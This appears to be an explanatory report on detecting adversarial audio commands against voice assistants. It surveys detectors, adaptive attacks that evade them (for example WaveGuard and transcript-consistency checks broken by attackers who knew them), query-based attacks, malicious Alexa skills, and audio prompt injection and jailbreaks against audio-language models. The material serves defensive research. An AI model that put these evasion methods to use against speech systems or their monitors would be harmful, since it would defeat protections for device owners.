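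For each unit, the software calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of ordinary recordings with an activation at least as high as the new one. If only eight of 800 ordinary recordings reach that level, the p-value is about 0.01. Some units will have low p-values by chance, so the software looks for more of them than chance would produce. It sorts the units by p-value and calculates a score for each possible cut-off α:

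F = k · ln(1/α)

Here k is the number of units with a p-value no higher than α. The recording's suspicion score is the highest score for any cut-off up to 0.5.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units. In an ordinary recording, about 50 of them will have a p-value of 0.05 or less, which gives a score of 50 × ln 20, or about 150. Other cut-offs give higher scores, but the maximum is typically about 368. If an altered recording has 200 units with a p-value of 0.05 or less, its score is at least 200 × ln 20, or about 599, so it stands out clearly. There are too many possible groups of units to test individually, but sorting the units by p-value is enough to find the highest-scoring group.

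On DeepSpeech, the researchers compared 200 ordinary recordings with 90 altered ones and achieved an AUC of 0.973 for Common Voice and 0.982 for LibriSpeech. Both results are slightly better than those for comparing the beginning with the whole. On Lingvo, with 100 recordings of each kind and a less perceptible attack, the AUC was only 0.755. The researchers gave no false-positive rate for any of these tests.

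These results also come from the best layer of each network. In another DeepSpeech layer, the AUC for LibriSpeech was 0.038, which means that altered recordings nearly always scored lower than ordinary ones. The scores still distinguished the two, but a check that flagged high scores would have flagged the wrong recordings. A provider would need examples of attacks to choose a layer, and the researchers left that choice for future work.

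### Comparing the sound with human pronunciation

A nonsense word can be a clear, stable sound, so the other checks may miss it. To catch attacks that use nonsense words, Bispham wanted a second recogniser that accepts a sound as a word only if a person would too. She tested FlexSR, a system based on a theory of how people recognise spoken words. It describes sounds by 18 features that all languages share, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate or air flows through the nose. According to the theory, people tolerate variation in some features, but a change in others makes them hear a different word or nonsense.

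Bispham proposed to keep the ordinary recogniser and use FlexSR only to confirm its transcript. In her experiments, Google Assistant transcribed "grurn thight voo" as "turn light blue". FlexSR would check whether that audio was an acceptable pronunciation of "turn light blue". FlexSR has no language model, so a mistake in one word would not make a mistake in the next more likely. Google Assistant, however, transcribed "skurn thight voo" as "screen side view", so changing only the first sound changed how it transcribed the other two words.

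The only version of FlexSR available to her was a smartphone app for language learners. She entered a word, played or spoke a sound, and the app listed any pronunciation errors. She tried 14 real words from her commands, spoken by a native speaker, and 42 synthesised nonsense words that rhymed with them. FlexSR rejected 36 of the nonsense words (86 per cent), as a detector should, but it also wrongly rejected half of the real words.

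The error rates for a whole command depend on how a check combines the results for each word. Suppose it flags a three-word command only if FlexSR rejects all three words. If the errors are independent, it would detect 63 per cent of nonsense commands and wrongly flag 12.5 per cent of genuine ones. This is better than judging a single word, but it would still raise far too many false alarms for daily use.

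FlexSR reported an extra sound in seven of the 42 nonsense words, such as an "s" at the start of "strai" when the expected word was "I", and in none of the real words. A check based only on extra sounds would have caused no false alarms in this test, but it would have missed the other 35 nonsense words.

Bispham also tried five of the mangled commands that Carlini and colleagues had used against Google Now. FlexSR accepted none of them and did not recognize one of the five as speech. When a person spoke the same five commands, it accepted two. It usually found many more errors in the mangled versions, so a limit of three errors would have accepted all five human commands and rejected four of the five attacks.

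Bispham suggests that a version designed for security could be less strict, since a language-learning app has to correct pronunciations that any listener would understand. In her comparison, a person spoke all the real words and a speech synthesiser produced all the nonsense words, so FlexSR may have responded partly to the synthetic voice. Including nonsense words spoken by a person and synthesised real words would have separated the effect of the voice from the effect of the words.

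### Tests on Whisper

DeepSpeech, Lingvo and the Kaldi models are older recognisers. Recent research often uses Whisper, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, but it still sometimes transcribes words from audio that contains no speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report that the small version of Whisper produced false transcripts for 72.6 per cent of the speech-free recordings they tested, and a large version for 86.9 per cent.

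Aparin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could distinguish these false transcripts from correct ones using Whisper's activations. The distinguishing information was concentrated in a few features and became clearer in the deeper layers. Adjusting such features while Whisper was running reduced the rate of false transcripts to 14.1 per cent for the small version and 27.3 per cent for the large one, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. This supports the idea that a recogniser's internal activity can reveal a baseless transcript. However, the recordings were not attacks, and an attacker's sound may produce different activity from ordinary noise.

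Wong (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, studied attacks on Whisper that suppress part of the transcript and found that a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, could be an effective defence. One of WaveGuard's transformations is a milder form of this filter. But Wong used the filter to protect the transcript, so the result doesn't give a detection rate or a false-positive rate for comparing transcripts before and after filtering.

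The most direct follow-up is *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), which presents a detector that varies the numerical precision of the recogniser. A neural network can store its numbers with 32 bits or, to save memory and time, with 16. Genuine speech should produce nearly the same result either way, while an attack may depend on small numerical details. In the paper's tests, the differences for genuine speech were close to zero. The paper also tested two other detectors and the older method of comparing the beginning with the whole, which has now been tried on Whisper.

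The AUC on Whisper ranged from 0.70 to 0.99 across the detectors and three number formats. A hybrid detector that combined differences in precision with other features scored at least 0.98 on one set of tests. These results suggest that a second analysis can still expose adversarial audio on a newer recogniser. The comparison on English speech did not include WaveGuard or a parallel recogniser, so it cannot be used to check their earlier figures.

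The number format greatly affected some detectors. One had an AUC of 0.95 when Whisper used one 16-bit format and 0.70 when it used another. A provider that changed the format to make its recogniser faster would therefore need to retest the detector.

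## What happens when the attacker knows the check?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from attacks that researchers designed to fool an unprotected recogniser. An attacker who knows about a check will also try to pass it, and tests on older attacks don't measure how hard that is. WaveGuard transcribes a recording before and after altering it. When it altered recordings by filtering them, it classified at least 99.5 per cent correctly in tests with attacks aimed at a chosen phrase. When its designers designed attacks to get past the check, the figure fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance.

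WaveGuard relies on the instability of adversarial audio, but that instability is only a side effect, and an attacker with a reason to remove it can try. The important question is how much harder removing it makes the attack.

### What a fair test requires

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), set the usual standard for testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. They estimate that almost no published defences were tested against such adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and circumvented every one. All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

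Almost all of the thirteen defences had already passed some kind of adaptive test, so it is not enough to test against an attacker who merely knows the defence exists. The attacker should know everything about it, including the recogniser, the check and its settings. A check that withstands this attacker also withstands anyone who knows less. The attack must also be designed for the particular check, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen. Researchers often reuse an attack that defeated an earlier defence instead.

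If an adaptive attack does little better than an ordinary one, the test may be weak. Mixup Inference, a defence for image classifiers, averages the classifier's answers over mixtures of images. It kept 63.4 per cent accuracy against an attack that ignored the defence and about 57 per cent against its designers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues included the mixing in their own attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent that the same classifier scored without the defence.

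Finally, the test should report how much the attacker had to change the sound to evade the check. With no limit on distortion, an attacker can always succeed, because the recording can be altered until it is simply a voice saying "unlock the front door". A success rate of 100 per cent is therefore uninformative when distortion is unlimited.

### An attack on the comparison of beginning and whole

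The only speech defence among the thirteen was Yang and colleagues' check, which transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and compares it with the full transcript. Yang and colleagues had tested it against three adaptive attacks, one of which was close to what Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. That attack did not always fool the detector, even with unlimited distortion. Such an attack should eventually succeed, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the test contained an error. They could not identify the error because the attack code was not public.

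In their own attack, they looked for a recording that produced the attacker's phrase when transcribed whole, and whose beginning produced the beginning of that phrase. They targeted the hardest version of the check, which cuts the recording at a random point between 20 and 80 per cent of its length. Recordings that were consistent at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the length were also consistent at the points between, so the random cut gave no real protection.

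Every recording produced the chosen phrase and passed the check. Distortion was measured as the largest change to any single measurement of the sound, on a scale with 65,536 levels. The median was 46 when the attack had to pass the check and 41 when it did not, an increase of 12 per cent, or about one decibel. The check's AUC of about 0.93 on older attacks did not indicate how little extra distortion an attacker would need to evade it.

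### WaveGuard's test of itself

Hussain and colleagues applied the same standard to WaveGuard. Their attacker knew the recogniser, DeepSpeech, and every detail of the transformation, even the random noise that one of them uses. The attack again had two conditions: the recogniser had to transcribe both the altered recording x′ and its transformed version g(x′) as the target phrase τ, so that

C(x′) = C(g(x′)) = τ

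When the attacker knows the check, the check has no difference to find. The experimenters used the same 100 recordings and at first let the attack change any measurement by up to 500, on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767. Two transformations withstood the attack at that limit, so the experimenters raised it for those two to 1,000 and then 4,000. Whenever the attack succeeded, it reduced its distortion, and the final average was often well below the limit.

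| Transformation | Largest change, on average | Level relative to the speech | AUC | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 81 | −45.3 dB | – | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 | 50% |
| Coarser measurements | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 | 50% |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram, limit 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 | 95.5% |
| Linear predictive coding, limit 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 | 86% |
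| Mel spectrogram, limit 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 | 84% |
| Linear predictive coding, limit 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 | 72.5% |
| Mel spectrogram, limit 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 | 50% |
| Linear predictive coding, limit 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 | 50% |

The first three transformations failed completely. At an AUC of 0.11, the altered recordings usually gave more consistent transcripts than genuine speech did. To get past filtering, the attacker had to add almost no extra distortion. Lowering the sampling rate raised the distortion about fourfold, but it was still quieter than the background noise in a quiet room, which Hussain and colleagues use for comparison and put at about 31 decibels below a person talking.

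Without a check, the attacker's alteration peaked at about half a per cent of the peak of the speech. It had to reach about 18 per cent to defeat the mel spectrogram and about 15 per cent to defeat linear predictive coding. An alteration survives these two methods only if it changes the information that matters for understanding speech, and a person is most likely to hear such changes.

This is the best evidence that an audio check can remain useful against someone who knows all about it, but the figures are upper limits on the noise an attacker must add, because someone else might find a quieter attack. A cruder version of the attack had failed against these two transformations, and Hussain and colleagues broke them only after modelling them more accurately. At the limit of 500, only 34 per cent of the recordings aimed at the mel spectrogram produced the exact phrase even before the transformation,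 so the attack often failed to meet its first condition as well as its second.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that speech is harder to attack than images because the transcripts of a recording and its transformed copy must match over a whole sequence of words, whereas two images need only receive the same label. That may be part of the explanation, but attackers still defeated the check on beginnings, which also works on sequences.

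### Other detectors under adaptive attack

The detectors that look inside the recogniser or vary its numerical precision rely on other side effects. Tramèr and colleagues report that attackers can often pass detectors for images by making the network's internal activity resemble its activity on a natural input. They also attacked EMPIR, an image defence in which three networks with different numerical precision vote on the answer. Its designers had reported 13.5 per cent accuracy under attack, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 1.5 per cent with smaller changes to the image. EMPIR's failure doesn't establish how well a detector that compares speech transcripts at different precisions would perform, because comparing transcripts is different from voting. Such a detector still needs to be tested against an attack aimed at it before anyone relies on it.

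Two papers from 2026 report adaptive tests of newer audio detectors, although neither detector checks commands to a home assistant. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector for language models that accept sound directly. It monitors attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the model. When the attacker manipulated attention less strongly, the detector found only 69 per cent of the attacks, and one in ten of its alarms was false. This change also made the attack somewhat less reliable, lowering its success rate by no more than 0.10.

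*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) tested a detector for voice scams on phone calls against three kinds of attacker: those who could only query it, those who knew its design and trained their own copy, and those with full access. Attackers with full access succeeded about 30 per cent of the time with small distortions and nearly always with larger ones. The paper argues that a scammer has little time to compute the distortion during a live call. That time limit doesn't protect a voice assistant, because an attacker can prepare a command days in advance.

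### What evasion costs in practice

A check that an attacker can beat may still make the attack louder, increase the number of attempts it takes, or stop it from working when played across a room. In 2020, studies rarely reported these effects. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues reviewed five defences for speech and speaker recognition in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) and found that none had figures for the extra resources or distortion an attacker would need.

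Researchers have measured distortion better than the other drawbacks of evading a check, at least on audio files. Their figures measure changes in the signal, not how much people notice, and Abdullah and colleagues point out that the field lacks a good measure of audible distortion. Louder distortion also matters only if someone is there to hear it, so an attacker who waits until the owner has gone out can accept a lot of noise, as long as the recogniser still transcribes the command.

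Some attacks add no noise. SMACK changes the rhythm and intonation of speech so that a recogniser mistranscribes it, for example turning "typhoon is coming" into "an iPhone is coming". In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) applied four of WaveGuard's transformations to ten SMACK recordings. Lowering the sampling rate changed three of the transcripts, the mel spectrogram transformation changed one, and the other two changed none, although SMACK had not been adapted to WaveGuard. SMACK is limited because the false transcript has to sound much like the real words.

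The number of queries an attack needs can limit attackers who can't see inside the recogniser. Wang and colleagues mention an attack that needs up to 30,000 queries to fool one commercial service. Abdullah and colleagues describe others that need hundreds of thousands, and note that most services charge for each query. But they also list attacks that need fewer than 15, because these exploit the way recognisers process sound in general.

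A check should increase the number of queries an attacker needs, because a recording must now both fool the recogniser and pass the check. As an illustration, if 15 of 2,000 nonsense phrases work, as in one of Bispham's experiments, and a check independently stops 90 per cent of those, the attacker would need about 1,330 attempts per success instead of 133. The tests of WaveGuard and of the comparison of beginnings gave the attacker full access, so they did not measure how many extra queries either check would require.

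The provider can also look for the queries themselves. In *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) observed that someone who builds an attack by trial and error sends many slightly different versions of the same recording. Their defence keeps the last k recordings in memory and compares the acoustic fingerprint of each new one with all of them. If sᵢ is its similarity to recording i and αᵢ is the weight of that recording, with the weights adding up to 1, the suspicion score is

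s = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₖsₖ

A score above a threshold is a sign that someone is developing an attack. Fingerprints suit this task because the small changes the attacker makes between attempts don't affect them.

Guo and colleagues report that the defence identified four existing attacks with more than 90 per cent accuracy on average. They found that it still worked when they tried to evade it by adding random noise to disturb the fingerprints and by mixing unrelated queries into the sequence. Moderate noise improved detection. This is one of the few tests of a fingerprint check against an adaptive attacker, but an attacker has other options, such as dividing the queries among several accounts. The defence also can't detect anyone who prepares the attack on a different recogniser and never queries the provider.

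That last option is not very promising. Abdullah and colleagues trained pairs of recognisers with the same design, data and settings, and found that recordings computed to fool one were extremely unlikely to fool the other. Attackers without a copy of the provider's recogniser therefore have to query it or use attacks that don't depend on one particular network.

### Playing the attack across a room

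The tests of WaveGuard and of the comparison of beginnings used audio files, but a real attacker usually has to play the sound through a loudspeaker. Abdullah and colleagues found only a few attacks that sounded clear to people and still worked this way. One took 18 hours to prepare and had a range of half a metre.

Devil's Whisper reported in 2020 that its attack, which hides commands in music, had a success rate of 98 per cent on commercial devices. Wang and colleagues later tested how well such attacks work on commercial assistants. All ten recordings fooled Google's and Microsoft's transcription services when uploaded as files, but none worked on Siri, Google Home, Amazon Echo, Bixby or Cortana when played from a loudspeaker. The assistants did recognise a clearly spoken command mixed into the same music at the same level, so the music alone does not explain the failures. Wang and colleagues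 suspect that the devices' initial processing removed the alteration that carried the command.

SMACK did better, with four successes in ten on Google Home and three in ten on Siri. These rates are very rough, since each attack was tested with only ten recordings, and they date from 2023. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) shows that newer alterations can still cause errors after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with smartphones. Across 100 altered recordings, the word error rate was 78 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for unaltered speech. Making a recogniser produce one particular command is much harder than making it produce wrong words.

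These results show how much protection the room gives, but not how much a check adds to it. The two can even work against each other. To survive in air, an attack needs a stronger alteration, and a stronger alteration is also harder for a check to disrupt. Wang and colleagues observed this with FakeBob, an attack on speaker recognition. Here are the numbers of recordings, out of ten, in which each transformation stopped the attack:

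| Transformation | FakeBob as a file | FakeBob played aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 10 | 7 |
| Coarser measurements | 5 | 1 |
| Mel spectrogram | 10 | 5 |
| Linear predictive coding | 6 | 0 |

Linear predictive coding, one of the two methods that performed best in WaveGuard's own adaptive test, stopped none of the recordings played aloud. In those recordings, the alteration was about as strong as the speech. An assistant may ignore such a noisy command even without a check. With white noise about 5 decibels below the voice, Siri responded to only 20 per cent of genuine wake words and Bixby to none, while Google Assistant still responded to 70 per cent.

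A complete test would aim an attack at the check, play it in ordinary rooms, and count the failures and the queries. None of the studies described here did all of this. The studies are also hard to compare because they use different recognisers and limits. The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in research on audio that defeats a language model's safeguards.

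### What fingerprints and Twice leave open

No adaptive test of Amazon's fingerprint matching appears to have been published. The closest comparison is with copyright filters, which also look for copies of known recordings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) built their own fingerprinting system on the principles of the music app Shazam and altered 30-second extracts of two pop songs to evade it. With strong enough alterations, the extracts also evaded AudioTag and YouTube's Content ID, although the researchers did not know how either system worked. Both services claimed to be robust to noise, but ordinary noise is random, and an attacker can concentrate the changes on whatever the fingerprint records.

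Saadatpanah and colleagues uploaded their songs as files, so the alterations did not have to survive being recorded by a microphone. But an attacker trying to avoid Amazon's stored fingerprints does not need to preserve a particular song. Any new recording of the command may work, as the altered Burger King advertisements suggest.

The live comparison between homes should be much harder to evade, because disguising a broadcast doesn't make its copies differ from each other. To avoid a match, the attacker would need a sound that produces a different fingerprint in each room but the same transcript in all of them. Whether such a sound exists is an open question. Without one, the attacker can still choose the words, the voice and the disguise, but has to give up broadcasting, the easiest way to reach a million speakers.

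Twice, by contrast, restricts which requests the attacker can make, but not the voice, the sound, the hour or the number of homes. Kwak and colleagues did not test an attacker who chose commands to suit the model. Its design suggests that such an attacker could pass by repeating one of the owner's usual requests, so knowing the owner's habits would help most. The malware that He and colleagues studied could gather this information while recording the owner's voice.

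To issue a sensitive command that the owner never gives, the attacker would have to find a wording that the classifier labels harmless and the assistant still recognizes. Some wordings will score lower than others, but the score also depends on the matched application, which the attacker can't change without changing what the command does. Twice probably gives the most protection to actions a household never requests by voice, and the least to those it requests every day.

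### Do attackers adapt, and do several checks help?

Defenders can reply that a full-knowledge test assumes an attacker hardly anyone will meet. Abdullah and colleagues argue similarly that attackers rarely have full access to a system such as Alexa and that computed attacks seldom transfer, so researchers should concentrate on attacks that already work without access. By that standard, a check that stops copied attacks is worth having even if an expert could beat it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test to support it, but they don't claim that the defences they broke are worthless.

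How much this reassures a provider depends on the check. An attacker needs expertise and access to the recogniser to evade WaveGuard's better transformations, but only a new recording to evade a stored fingerprint. Even when expertise is needed, one expert may be enough, because others can copy a working attack, at least until the provider retrains the recogniser.

The other reply is to combine checks. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks pass both. But an adaptive attacker will look for the attacks that both checks miss. EMPIR combined three networks in this way, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that combining weak defences still seems to produce a weak defence. They also found that complicated defences often depend on one or two components, which the attacker can target.

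Combining checks works better when passing one makes another harder to pass. An attack strong enough to survive both being played in a room and WaveGuard may be too noisy for the assistant to recognise. An attacker who sends a separate recording to each home to avoid a match between them needs a loudspeaker in every home. If the provider also uses Twice, the attacker must also know each household's habits. Abdullah and colleagues similarly recommend a defence for every component of the speech-processing chain, because each has its own weaknesses.

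Wang and colleagues recommend combining signal processing with liveness detection, and their results for SMACK support this. WaveGuard's transformations hardly affected SMACK, but Void, a liveness detector that looks for the spectral traces of a loudspeaker, rejected 80 per cent of the SMACK recordings. However, the recordings had not been adapted to evade Void, which also rejected 23 per cent of live human speech.

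A simple replay attack avoids most of the combined checks. A recording of the owner making a frequent request contains no adversarial audio, matches no recording from another home and gets a low score from Twice. Only the liveness detector tests for replay, and Void, one such detector, accepted 26 per cent of replayed commands.

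## What do false alarms cost, and what should follow a flag?

Every check a provider adds also flags some genuine commands. Suppose two checks each wrongly flag 3.4 per cent of genuine commands, and their errors are independent. If either check can raise the alarm, the combined false-positive rate is about 6.7 per cent. Attacks are rare, so nearly all alarms will be false even if both checks are accurate.

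### Why most alarms are false

Kwak and colleagues tested Twice, their check on the wording of commands, using two months of data containing 34.6 million commands. If one command in 100,000 were hostile, a rate chosen here for illustration, there would be 346 attacks. At the equal error rate of 3.4 per cent, a check would catch 334 of them but also flag about 1.18 million genuine commands, so only about one alarm in 3,500 would be real.

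If b is the share of commands that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the probability that a flagged command is an attack is

P(attack | flag) = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

With so few attacks, a better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 346, only about one alarm in 3,400 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Establishing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence would take a test of about 300,000 genuine commands with no false alarms, and WaveGuard's test had 100 genuine recordings.

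Whether 1.18 million false alarms are tolerable depends on who deals with them. A security team would have to examine about 19,000 a day. If the 2.6 million users dealt with them instead, each would average less than one in two months. If entering a PIN takes five seconds, users would spend about 1,600 hours in total on false alarms, or nearly five hours for each attack caught. That may be justified to prevent theft from a bank account, but not to prevent a prank.

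A provider can reduce the number of false alarms by screening only sensitive commands. Kwak and colleagues found 262,887 of these commands in November and 260,406 in December, about 1.5 per cent of all commands. The table assumes that all 346 attacks are among them.

| Commands screened | False-positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4% | 1,176,000 | 334 | 1 in 3,500 |
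| Sensitive only | 3.4% | 17,800 | 334 | 1 in 54 |
| Sensitive only, flagging nearly all of them | 95.7% | 500,000 | 331 | 1 in 1,500 |

The count of sensitive commands is too low because Kwak and colleagues removed duplicates. In November alone, 415,831 people gave at least one sensitive command. If the true count were twice as high, about one in 108 alarms in the second row would be real.

The third row assumes that the global model of Twice would flag owners' sensitive commands as often as it flagged those in the December test. A check that screens only sensitive commands therefore needs to use other evidence, such as the sound or the household's habits.

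For the riskiest actions, always asking the user to confirm may be better than any detector. In November, people gave 25,614 commands about mobile payments and 5,201 about changing a PIN, password or unlock pattern, together about one command in 550. Confirming all of these would interrupt people far less often than a check that wrongly flags one command in 29, and every attack on those actions would trigger a confirmation request. Most of the other sensitive commands were less serious, since alarms and screenshots made up 83 per cent of the sensitive commands that month.

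### Who is wrongly flagged

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between users. If every user gives the same number of commands, a check that wrongly flags 2 per cent of commands from 95 per cent of users and 30 per cent from the rest has an overall rate of only 3.4 per cent. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) makes this criticism of the equal error rate, which does not measure how errors are distributed across groups.

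The best evidence of such differences comes from detectors of synthetic speech, which are among the defences that examine the source of a sound. *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested six of these detectors on about 900,000 recordings of real people and found that most were biased by gender, age and accent. It also tested them on 21,855 recordings of people who stutter, with repeated syllables, drawn-out sounds and pauses. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled stuttered speech as synthetic more often than fluent speech.

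Some of the difference may come from recording conditions rather than stuttering, because the detectors were trained on one collection of speech and the stuttered recordings came from another. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) also reports a detector that showed no bias by age, gender, ethnicity or first language, so bias is not inevitable. The detector's few mistakes were on recordings of much lower quality. But it became less accurate as recordings got shorter or noisier, and commands to smart speakers are often both.

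Checks that compare two transcripts could have a similar problem. If a recogniser struggles with someone's speech, a small change to the audio may change the transcript and trigger an alarm. A provider would have to test this with people who stutter or have strong accents. Twice doesn't examine the voice, so its false alarms mainly affect other people, such as newcomers and people trying a command for the first time.

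Liveness detection would reject people who speak through a machine. Someone with a severe speech impairment may use a speech-generating device, which reads typed or selected words aloud in a synthetic voice. Esposito cites a study of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who used such voices to send messages through Siri and an Echo. Another project let disabled people command Google Assistant with a brain-computer interface and synthetic speech. The same problem arises with Carlini and colleagues' proposal that an assistant drop any command their classifier judges to be machine-generated.

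Esposito therefore suggests that owners choose how far a device tolerates artificial voices:

| Level | Commands the device plays to itself | Other synthetic voices | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepted | Accepted | No protection against artificial voices |
| 1 | Rejected | Accepted | An attacker can use a separate loudspeaker |
| 2 | Rejected | Accepted only if the device has learned the voice | The owner has to train the device |
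| 3 | Rejected | Rejected | People who rely on a synthetic voice are shut out |

He considers Level 2 the best compromise. It works less well if the owner's synthetic voice is publicly available, because an attacker who knows which voice it is can generate commands in it. In 2023 he placed most commercial devices at Level 0 and found that research concentrated on Level 3. No existing product or defence fully achieved Level 1 or 2. His own check for self-issued commands was an attempt at Level 1.

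The levels apply to detectors that judge the voice, but matching recordings between homes can also harm people who speak through a synthetic voice. If two of them give the same command at the same time through the same voice, their commands might look like a broadcast. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring more than two matching copies before it blocks a command.

### What the assistant can do after a flag

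The simplest response to a flag is to ignore the command silently, as Amazon's devices do when they recognise an advertisement. This suits a broadcast, because nobody in the room is waiting for an answer. But if the device ignores an owner's genuine command, the owner won't know what went wrong and will probably repeat it.

Bispham proposed that the assistant block the command and say aloud that it may have detected an attack. She suggested that an emotional synthetic voice might make the warning more effective. A spoken warning helps only if someone hears it, and Esposito's tests in three households give an idea of how far an Echo's sound carries. People always noticed its self-issued commands from the same room and about two-thirds of the time from the next room, but never from further away.

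Carlini and colleagues considered having the assistant beep, vibrate or light up whenever it accepts a command. They found that an attacker could hardly cancel out the beep with an opposing sound wave, even in a mathematical model that made this much easier than in a real room. A loud noise could cover the beep but might startle the owner. The greater danger is that people start to ignore the signal, as studies have found they do with other security warnings. A light also helps only if the owner knows what it means, and in Esposito's survey of 18 Echo users, just 27 per cent knew that a green light meant a call was in progress.

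A notification after the action helps only if the owner can undo the action, so the assistant may need to ask a question before carrying out a flagged command. An attack played through a television broadcast or a doctored song can't react to the question, although the attacker can include a predictable reply in the audio. Malware with access to a microphone and a loudspeaker can listen to the question and respond.

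| Response | Can a recording made in advance get past it? | Can malware that listens and speaks get past it? | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, silent or with an alert | No | No | The command fails |
| "Are you sure?" | Yes, by including "yes" after a pause | Yes | A few seconds |
| Repeating a random word | Only by a lucky guess | Yes | A little more effort |
| Spoken PIN | Only if the attacker knows the PIN | Yes, after overhearing it | People nearby may hear the PIN |
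| Approval on a phone | No | Not through sound alone | The owner needs the phone and has to use it |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | Yes, if nobody cancels | Yes, if nobody cancels | Waiting |

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues looked for a question that people could answer but machines couldn't. They tested audio CAPTCHAs, which are recordings of letters or digits distorted to make them hard for software to transcribe. They used 50 challenges from each of two CAPTCHA systems. Google's speech recognition service transcribed more than half of one set and more than two-thirds of the other perfectly. About 80 per cent of its answers were at least mostly right, and one of the CAPTCHA systems also accepted answers that were almost correct. Speech recognition has improved since then.

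Bispham suggested a question that tests understanding instead of hearing, so that an owner could override a false alarm. In 2020, she expected such a question to be difficult for a bot. Language models can now answer many everyday questions, so malware connected to one could probably pass. The question would still stop a command played in a broadcast, because a broadcast can't respond to it.

A second factor is stronger if it doesn't use sound. With Twice, users enter a PIN on their phone, which a loudspeaker can't do. Many smart speakers have no keypad, and Esposito noted in 2023 that owners had to say their PINs aloud. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito and colleagues built a malicious skill that imitates Alexa and can ask for the PIN. By adding more than 400 ten-second pauses to its replies, the skill could stay open for over an hour, waiting for the owner to speak. Voice matching is no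 substitute for a PIN, since He and colleagues passed it with commands assembled from other recordings.

Approval on a phone avoids these problems, but it may exclude someone who uses a voice assistant because they can't use their hands. They might instead approve the request with a switch or another device they already use. In Twice, the check learns from every command approved with the right PIN, so an attacker who knows the PIN can train the check to accept later attacks.

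A delay works best for actions that can wait. The assistant could hold a bank transfer for an hour and notify the owner's phone, which gives the owner time to cancel. It can't do the same with a request to unlock the door while the owner stands outside. If the owner doesn't see the notification in time, the attack succeeds without the attacker having to respond to anything.

Carlini and colleagues also tried a response that doesn't require a flag. They removed a random part of every recording before transcription, hoping this would reduce accuracy more for mangled commands than for genuine speech. Removing 20 per cent reduced the share of mangled sentences transcribed correctly from 41.74 to 7.49 per cent, but accuracy on genuine speech fell by 14.35 per cent. Removing 8 per cent lowered accuracy on genuine speech by only 1.06 per cent, but 26.60 per cent of the mangled sentences were still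 transcribed correctly. The method replaces false alarms with misheard commands, which owners may find just as annoying.

There seems to be no recent user study of how people respond to confirmation questions from voice assistants. Without one, a provider can't tell how many false alarms people will tolerate before they approve everything or switch the check off.

### Limits on time and computing

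Engineers told Kwak and colleagues that running extra machine learning on every command could cost too much and slow the assistant down, which favours simple checks. Twice took half a second to train one user's model on an ordinary desktop computer. Training models for the 661 people who gave at least 500 commands in November would take less than six minutes, while training one for each of the 2.6 million users would take about 15 days.

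Transcribing every command twice takes far more computing power. If transcription takes up most of a processor's time, a machine that handles 100 voice sessions would manage only about 50. If the provider transcribed only sensitive commands twice, and these made up 3 per cent of all commands, the transcription work would grow by about 3 per cent.

Answering the question that follows a flag usually takes the owner longer than the check. If 3.4 per cent of genuine commands lead to a five-second PIN request, the average delay is 0.17 seconds per command, about 1,500 times as long as Twice needs to classify one. Halving the false-positive rate would therefore save owners much more time than speeding up the classifier.

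## Do these checks work for assistants built on large language models?

The checks described so far were designed for commands with one intent and one resulting action. An assistant built on a large language model can turn one request into several actions and can act on text that nobody spoke.

### What Alexa+ and Gemini for Home can do

Amazon introduced Alexa+ in February 2025 as an assistant that can use several services in a row. If someone asks it to book lunch and tell a friend, it reserves the table and then texts the friend. Each step is a tool call, a structured instruction from the language model to another program, such as "unlock: front door". The tools cover restaurants, taxis, groceries and smart-home devices. *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (2025), Amazon's announcement for developers, also describes ticket purchases with a payment method stored in the customer's account.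 If a service has no interface for other programs, Alexa+ can navigate its website as a person would.

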